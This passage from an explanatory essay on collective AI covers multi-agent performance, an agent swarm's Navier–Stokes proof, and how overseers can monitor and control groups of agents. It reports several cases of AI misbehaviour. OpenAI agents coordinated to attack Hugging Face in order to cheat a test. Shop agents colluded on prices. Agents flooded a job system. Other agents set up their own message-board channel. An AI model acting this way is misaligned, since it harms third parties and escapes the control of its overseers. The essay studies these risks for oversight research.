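Success was higher with personas in all four models, but adding the theory-of-mind instruction lowered it in three. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance. Qwen3 agents sometimes reasoned about one another in endless loops, and Riedl had to tell them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.

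The game also has something close to a central controller. A program stores the target, compares the total with it and broadcasts to the whole group whether the total is too high or too low. In a thermostat, the sensor and the setpoint do this job. The agents correct the error and, most importantly, divide the work among themselves, which the broadcast doesn't specify how to do.

As Riedl points out, the game also does not show that ten agents are better than one. A single agent choosing all ten numbers would have 501 possible totals to search, and could find the right one in at most nine rounds by halving the range each time.

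### When many agents beat one

Ten agents use more computing than one, so a fair comparison gives the single agent the same budget. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose a measure called collaboration gain:

$$\Gamma = \frac{\Phi_M}{\Phi_S}$$

Here $\Phi_M$ is the group's performance and $\Phi_S$ is the best that one agent can do with the group's entire budget. A $\Gamma$ above 1 means working together helped. Nobody can be sure of having found the best way to use a single agent, and comparing the group with a poorly used one can make $\Gamma$ look too high.

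Much of the published evidence for AI groups has this problem. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-analysed nine studies, including one by Choi and colleagues in which five agents debated their answers. A single agent averaged 67.0 per cent and the group scored 71.5 per cent after debating, but a majority vote on the five agents' answers before the debate scored 74.7 per cent. The benefit came from having five answers, and the debate reduced it.

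Overall, groups did no better than several independent answers or a single agent on a matched budget in 74 per cent of 474 comparisons. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this figure doesn't describe the whole literature. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for questions that take several steps to answer. With the same number of "thinking" tokens (the word fragments that language models process), one agent matched or beat five kinds of group unless it had become worse at using the material available to it.

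According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, communication can still help when the agents hold different evidence, when an outside check accepts good changes and rejects bad ones, or when the agents run different models that make different mistakes. If all the agents have the same evidence, their messages can't add information about the answer, although reading them gives each agent another chance to think.

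Groups whose members hold different evidence can still choose badly. In "hidden profile" tests, the facts that everyone has favour the wrong option, while facts scattered among the members favour the right one. Anthropic gave such tests to groups of four agents choosing between two options. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, but those running other models managed only 17 to 36 per cent, which is worse than chance. One agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Splitting the evidence among agents therefore makes sense mainly when there is too much of it for one.

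An orchestrator can run into the same limit. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, a theoretical paper from 2026, treats the amount an orchestrator can read as a bottleneck. If the paper is right, the number of agents times the length of each report must fit within that amount, and adding agents beyond that point can dilute the useful information.

The type of task matters at least as much as the number of agents. Kim and colleagues compared 260 combinations of model, task and agent arrangement at matched computing budgets. The best group did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent, on financial analysis that an orchestrator could divide into separate parts. On planning in a game where each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of group did at least 39 per cent worse than a single agent, and the worst did 70 per cent worse. Groups also tended to do worse on tasks where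 a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. If that pattern holds, the tasks on which groups are worth using will get harder as models improve.

A central controller helped to contain mistakes. By Kim and colleagues' measure, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and groups with an orchestrator 4.4 times, because the orchestrator checked work before using it. The "CEO" in the game-building experiment may have made so little difference because its instructions let it assign work but nothing required the other agents' work to be checked.

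Searching software for security flaws suits groups better, since one agent missing a flaw doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum and 15 open-source projects to search. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. The group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's flaws were in places where the independent agents had not been told to look, and excluding those, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Both methods found only 12 of the same flaws. The group's advantage was that its members could choose where to look, build tools and specialize, though an independent agent with the same freedom might have gained some of that advantage too.

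### Conventions without a leader

Agents can also agree on something that has no right answer. In a naming game, members of a population meet in pairs and try to use the same name for a thing. Once one name has a small lead, agents that choose it succeed more often, so it spreads. Baronchelli and colleagues showed in 2006 that simulated agents can reach a shared vocabulary this way without central control, as *Lexical Consensus* (2026) recounts.

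In 2025, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli rewarded pairs of language-model agents for choosing the same name, and a single convention spread through the whole population. Some populations favoured particular names even though agents tested alone had no such preference, so the bias arose from the interaction. Agreement isn't inevitable. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) and *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) examine how the pattern of contacts between agents affects whether they agree or break into factions.

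Copies of one model may also agree without influencing one another. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on an early version of the game project, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". To tell a convention from a shared habit, researchers can run the same population many times. If different runs settle on different names, interaction between the agents must partly determine the choice.

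Agents sometimes set up their own means of communication. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes 18,000 posts on a German message board by agents that said they were OpenAI's and used the board to communicate during a web-retrieval task.

### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

In the largest well-documented case of AI agents solving a problem as a group, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The agents proved that a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

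OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives this account of the work:

1. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems, OpenAI staff set agents to work on all the open ones and on some easier questions.
2. They divided the agents into groups and allowed messages only within each group. Some groups received versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that called for a proof that flow always stays smooth, and others received versions that called for a disproof.
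3. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction in about 50 hours. The staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the new result.
4. The staff encouraged groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to others.
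5. A group of about 10,000 agents that had received such guidance found the solution, 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

People therefore supplied much of the central control. They set the goal, decided which problems deserved more agents and carried ideas between groups. In a bee swarm, the scouts' dances shift effort towards a promising site, but here the staff redirected the effort. The staff could set the goal without knowing the solution, though, and the agents had to find the proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* likewise describes the agents as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

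In its account, OpenAI does not explain how the 10,000 agents in the winning group divided the work or whether some directed others. It reports that work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output. If all of that came from the 10,000 agents, each sent about 270 messages, or three an hour, and produced about 48,000 tokens for every message. This suggests that the agents spent most of their effort on their own reasoning and consulted one another occasionally.

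The agents also built on other people's work. According to Quanta Magazine, the solution relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed, which combined infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. The remaining difficulty was to keep the outside force smooth. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's solution followed a method similar to that of Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on the same family of problems. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI adopted their method after learning of their progress, while OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release.

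The proof shows that a large group of agents, with human direction, can solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for about 90 years, but not how much the messages between agents contributed. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost at "millions of dollars". OpenAI does not report a run in which the same number of agents worked on the same budget without communicating, which would be the most direct test of collective intelligence in this case.

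### How AI groups differ from swarms and tissues

Simulated ants following very simple rules can carry a load much as real ones do, but AI groups depend far more on the ability of their members. In Riedl's game, groups running the smallest model mostly failed, while groups running larger ones usually succeeded. This fits Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell's emphasis on capable members. However, a capable member may also be able to do the whole task alone, which is rarely true of an ant or a cell.

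Agents that run the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose five agents are each right 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right about 84 per cent of the time, but if they always err together, the vote is no more accurate than a single agent. Cells in a body carry nearly the same genes, but their positions and histories make them behave differently. AI agents need similar sources of difference, such as different evidence, tools or personas. Mixing models may not be enough. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined two small models, their errors became less alike, but the accuracy of their vote hardly changed.

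People set an AI group's task, whereas a swarm needs a nest because of how it lives. Some biological experiments fall in between. *Cognition spaces* discusses *Physarum polycephalum*, a giant single-celled slime mould that can connect food sources by short routes when an experimenter confines it to a maze. The walls limit what the organism can do without containing the answer, so the solution comes partly from the mould and partly from the person who built the maze. OpenAI's choice of problem versions played a similar part, and its staff went further by redirecting the search while it was under way.

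Finally, AI agents have no stake in their group's survival, unlike bees and cells. A bee that helps her swarm find a good nest helps her relatives, and a cell that harms the body usually dies with it. During the Navier–Stokes effort, by contrast, OpenAI moved agents between problems and switched them to a newer version of the model. Any common goal the agents have must come from training and instructions, and they can lose it if different people give them conflicting tasks.

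Because of these differences, only some methods and findings from biology carry over to AI groups. Researchers can still test for a controller by removing an orchestrator, replacing it with an ordinary worker or giving one agent false information, and then checking whether the effect spreads. Combining judgments still helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Bees that scout rival sites inhibit one another with stop signals. This method could be worth trying in AI groups, but its benefits would need new evidence, because a stop signal to a language model is an argument that may or may not change its output.

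Biological findings about group size and robustness apply less well to AI agents. Groups of about 80 ants solved the T-shaped puzzle more reliably than groups of seven, but in Riedl's preliminary runs each extra agent lowered the odds of success by about 8 per cent. A team with one orchestrator may stop if that agent fails, whereas an ant colony carries on after losing a worker. Unlike a scout bee, a single agent may also have worked out the entire plan. To find out, researchers would have to read the record of what each agent knew when it acted.

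## How to oversee AI systems that act as a group

AI developers mostly test a model's safety by watching one copy work for one user, but a team of well-behaved copies can still cause harm. Their abilities may combine into something dangerous, one agent's error may spread to the rest, or the group may pursue a goal that nobody gave to any of its members.

### What tests of single agents can miss

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can together gain a forbidden capability that neither could gain alone. In its example, gaining the forbidden capability requires two others, and each agent has only one of them. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that exchange messages. The proofs show that testing agents one at a time can't guarantee that a group is safe, but they don't show how often real groups are unsafe.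 Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real case, an espionage campaign disclosed in 2025, in which the harm lay in the combined work of several agents.

The evidence on spreading errors comes mainly from simulated teams. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, traced a single false claim through teams of language-model agents. In their model, a rare false claim starts to spread if

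$$\beta\rho > \delta$$

Here $\beta$ is the chance that an agent adopts the claim from a colleague who holds it, $\delta$ is the chance that an agent drops it in a given round, and $\rho$ depends on who reads whom. If five agents all read one another, $\rho$ is 4, so with $\beta$ at 10 per cent the claim spreads unless $\delta$ is above 40 per cent. In the team's decentralized groups, the best fit for $\delta$ was only 2.5 per cent, and the claim reached about 98 per cent of agents. The formula does not capture every danger, because an early error can pass all the way down a one-way chain even though $\rho$ is 0.

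Bad behaviour, like false claims, may spread between agents. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to work independently instead coordinated during a cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face. Some cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue. Anderson cautions that it is unclear how strongly the agents influenced each other, because they may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

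Copies of one model can also fail together without influencing one another. When Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity, the agents flooded it with requests. In one run they made 2.4 million, of which the system accepted 117.

There is much less evidence that a group can acquire a new goal of its own. So far this has been argued but not observed. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents running competing shops matched one another's prices to the penny, even without a private channel. Nobody had told them to collude, but each had been told to maximize its own profit, which could explain the result without a group goal. Anderson argues that groups of misaligned agents will tend towards more ambitious goals than their members, since agents with ambitious goals have more reason to recruit help. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face kept to the modest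 goal of getting the answers to their test.

### Nine agents and one missed problem

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams running the same model. The standard team had a manager, which divided the job into eight parts, and eight coders, which could not message one another. They tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, running each arrangement about 30 times per model.

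In one task, the agents built a program to decide which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They were told to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14. As 28 patients had sepsis, any program within budget would miss at least half of them, and the agents had to decide which goal to give up.

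A team's safety on one task was a poor guide to its safety on another. On the first task, teams running Mythos Preview, the most capable model, caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single Mythos agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two models. But on the second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others.

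Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group leave a problem for someone else. They had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos teams did each of these less often than single agents, even though any of a team's nine agents could have done them. Across the five models, a single agent's advantage over a team fell from 24 points to 4 once the analysis accounted for these behaviours.

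This evidence is good but has some weaknesses. The researchers assigned the team arrangements at random but not the behaviours, so something else may have caused both the missed tests and the missed patients. The model that read the transcripts also knew how each run had ended, though it had to support its judgments with quotations. On the news task, the same behaviours explained only 16 per cent of the gap, and that could be due to chance.

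The team then tried to close the gap. A *safety lead* was a coder with responsibility for the whole system's safety and authority to change any file. A *safety specification* was a document in which the manager set out the system's safety requirements before dividing the work. The average gains over the standard team, in percentage points, were:

| Change | Sepsis cases caught | News safety score |
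|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) | 4.3 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (could be chance) |
| Specification and lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The case for using both is stronger than for using either alone, since the lead made almost no difference on the news task. Group chat had inconsistent effects. On the sepsis task, it raised the Mythos teams' score by 54 points but lowered the Opus 4.6 teams' score by 3. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either.

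A program that treated everyone, including people who didn't need it, would catch every case, so a higher score is not always better. Srinivasan and colleagues aimed to make teams choose as a single agent would, which makes sense only if the single agent chooses well. They tested only Claude models.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

Srinivasan's agents all worked on the same job. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that serve different people who share something scarce. In 77 scenarios, they compared one coordinator acting for everyone with a team in which each person had a separate agent. These are the results for two Claude models when the separate agents could exchange messages:

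| What people shared | Measure | Coordinator (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | Separate agents (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A budget for AI computing | Share of the best possible value | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| A software release deadline | Share of the best possible value | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |

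In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a shared meal order or booking. The coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

Without messages, the teams sharing a computing budget achieved only 7 and 2 per cent of the possible value. In the clinic, however, teams without messages did at least as well as teams with them for four of the five models, probably because the agents could still read shared patient notes.

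The separate agents failed for different reasons. As groups sharing a computing budget grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent, which looks like diffusion of responsibility. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents often had the information they needed but did not act on it. When they missed a patient whose details had arrived over several calls, one agent had all the facts by the end in 80 per cent of cases. The personal assistants often acted too early. Other agents had almost always sent the user's request to the agent placing the order, but that agent had received it before ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases.

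The remedies that worked differed too:

- *Computing budget.* An extra agent that led the others improved results at every group size. With instructions to rank jobs by value, it also beat the single coordinator in groups of 4 and 8.
- *Clinic.* Explicit instructions, such as to book the patient before ending the call, raised the Opus 5 team's success from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. The coordinator's 84 per cent was without those instructions, so this does not show that teams are better.
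- *Shared orders.* When the researchers reran orders that Opus 5 teams had got wrong, 46 per cent came out right with no changes and 47 per cent when only a lead could place the order. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73 per cent.

A lead agent therefore does not solve the problem in every case. A single coordinator for everyone may also be unacceptable, because a patient may want an agent that acts only for them.

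### Where an overseer can act

An overseer can act on a group without putting one agent in charge, for instance by changing the rules of interaction. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of agents ran competing firms and chose how much of each product to sell. Half of 90 runs ended in severe collusion, with the firms dividing the market between them. A ban in the agents' instructions made no reliable difference. When a program checked the public results and imposed penalties from a published list, severe collusion fell to 5 runs in 90. The program was a limited kind of controller, since it enforced rules but did not decide what the firms should sell.

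Overseers can also act on the group's shared memory. Xie and colleagues added software that recorded which earlier messages each claim came from and intervened when a doubtful claim began to spread. This kept the false claim from taking hold in at least 89 per cent of runs, without changing which agents could talk to each other.

Restricting agents' permissions can limit the damage, whatever the cause. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) suggest that an agent that creates another should generally pass on only some of its own permissions. They also point to a long-standing rule in human organizations that nobody should both start and approve an important action.

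Overseers also need to measure the group as a whole. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends testing for behaviour that emerges between agents even when each agent has passed its own safety test. But according to *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), existing methods check one agent or one step at a time, and none gives the probability that a whole group will meet its requirements. A synergy score would not give this probability either, because colluding firms and a good medical team may both score highly.

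Finally, an overseer can appoint a coordinator, which may not need to be the strongest model. Kim and colleagues found that groups with capable workers and a weaker coordinator did better than groups with weaker workers and a capable coordinator, though they measured success at a web-research task, not safety.

### When the coordinator fails

A coordinator checks what the other agents send it, but it also passes on its own mistakes. This may explain why Kim and colleagues found that an orchestrator limited errors, while Xie and colleagues found that groups were especially sensitive to errors at a central agent. In Xie's centralized groups, a false claim eventually reached every agent.

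*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models the benefit of a coordinator by assuming that workers make independent errors and that the coordinator catches a fixed share of them. Suppose nine workers each have a 5 per cent chance of spoiling their part of a job. Without a coordinator, the chance that at least one part is spoiled is 37 per cent. A coordinator that catches three quarters of the errors reduces this to 11 per cent.

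Now suppose the coordinator sometimes makes an error of its own, which spoils all nine parts. If the aim is to avoid any failure, the coordinator is still worth having if it errs less than about 29 per cent of the time. But if the aim is to minimize the average number of spoiled parts, it does more harm than good once it errs more than about 4 per cent of the time. A coordinator can make failures rarer but larger, so whether to appoint one depends on how much worse a large failure would be.

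Separating the roles reduces this risk. Srinivasan's safety lead was a coder, not the manager that assigned the work. Making the manager responsible for safety concerns did not reliably close the gap. Anderson adds that a monitor should run on a different model from the agents it watches, ideally one from a different family, so that the monitor and the agents are less likely to fail together.

Making the coordinator replaceable should also help. A slime mould slug can regrow a severed tip, and a team could likewise have a standing rule for choosing a new lead. Removing the lead halfway through a sepsis run would test this rule.

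### Tracing harm to local interactions

In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) propose looking for the causes of group-level harm in local interactions, where one agent's output becomes another's input. Researchers would choose a harm, guess which local conditions are enough to produce it, and try to produce it in a simulation. They would then test ways to prevent the harm and compare the results with real systems.

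Changing how members of a group interact is a more promising way to oversee AI agents than ants, because people design the channels through which AI agents interact. If a harm depends on what each agent sees or which agent acts first, a developer can change those conditions.

One example is a simulated news feed of 48 items, reshuffled for every visit. The agents almost always endorsed items near the top. They were more likely to choose an item near the top if it had a visible "like", but many likes had no more effect than a few, and popular items lower down got almost no attention.

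The experiment separates two possible causes of herding. The stronger one was the agents' tendency to favour the top of the list, rather than an interaction between them. An agent would presumably do this even if it were alone, and many such agents would converge if a website showed them all the same list. Studying only how agents affect one another could miss this response to a common signal.

As with the models of rock ants, a simulation may produce a pattern through a different mechanism than the real system does. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and require comparison with real systems, but the news-feed example does not include one.

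### Agents from different organizations

Many of these remedies assume that somebody can impose them. Reid and colleagues, who wrote their framework for the Australian government, distinguish three situations:

- *Singular governance.* One organization runs every agent and can change any of them.
- *Federated governance.* Several organizations agree on common rules, for example to use a marketplace, but each controls only its own agents.
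- *Open environments.* Agents meet on public networks where no central authority sets the rules.

For each, they ask who can trace an outcome to its cause, authorize agents, supervise them and test the system. The framework is mainly useful for showing when a remedy can't be applied. A company can give a safety lead authority over every file in its own project, but not over a supplier's files. A booking platform can require agents to read their messages before they order, but on the open internet there may be no platform to require this.

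The framework does not identify which controls work best, and it is based on little experience beyond the first situation. In mid-2026, the firms that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely built systems of connected agents on purpose, so much of the framework's material on the other two situations is preparation for problems that may arise.

### Causal tests as assurance

Some safety methods depend on agents not acting as one. In AI debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides to help a judge find the truth. This fails if the two share some other goal. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that their result for ruling out a collective agent could provide assurance for such methods. The result holds only if, among other conditions, the members' policies never change and the simpler model of the group keeps all the detail in what the group observes.

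Language models don't clearly meet these conditions. A model's policy is arguably fixed if developers don't retrain it or change its instructions, since the same text always gives the same range of responses. The result might then show that a pair of debaters is not a non-trivial agent. But that would offer little reassurance, because a fixed policy can still be very capable, and two models' fixed policies could favour the same false answer. If the simpler model instead summarizes the long messages that the debaters read, it loses detail and the result no longer applies.

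The theory also describes agents that have settled into stable strategies, not ones still learning. Jørgensen and colleagues have not yet tested it on language models. For now, the experiments behind the theory are more useful than the proof. An overseer could change one debater's incentives or information and check whether the other responds as an opponent would. A suspicious response would justify investigating, but a normal one would be evidence only about the changes the overseer had tried.

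### Who answers for a group's act

A firm can be held responsible for what its staff do together because it can pay damages, change its policy and keep to the change, but a team of AI agents can do none of this in its own right. Reid and colleagues point out that dismissal and liability do not deter agents, and they want an identifiable person or organization to be responsible for each agent.

Responsibility for a group of agents is fairly simple to assign when one organization runs them all, since it can answer for the whole group. It is much harder when the agents belong to different owners. Suppose several shops' agents keep prices high by matching one another, as in Anthropic's experiment. Each owner could truthfully say that they had asked only for a good profit, so nobody would answer for the high prices even though every agent had someone responsible for it.

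This is diffusion of responsibility again, among people instead of agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives developers and those who deploy agents separate duties, but makes designing system-wide safety controls a shared duty. Srinivasan's results are a reason to be wary of sharing it, because making every coder responsible for the whole system did not work, while making one coder responsible for it often did. People may behave differently from agents, but it would be safer to make one party responsible for how the agents interact.

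When agents interact on a marketplace, the best candidate to answer for any harm they cause together is usually the marketplace's operator, who sets the rules, can see all the prices and can suspend an agent. The operator should not take all the blame, because an owner who gives an agent reckless instructions is still at fault. An open environment may have no operator, and governments would then have to decide who should answer for the harm or whether to allow such agents there at all.
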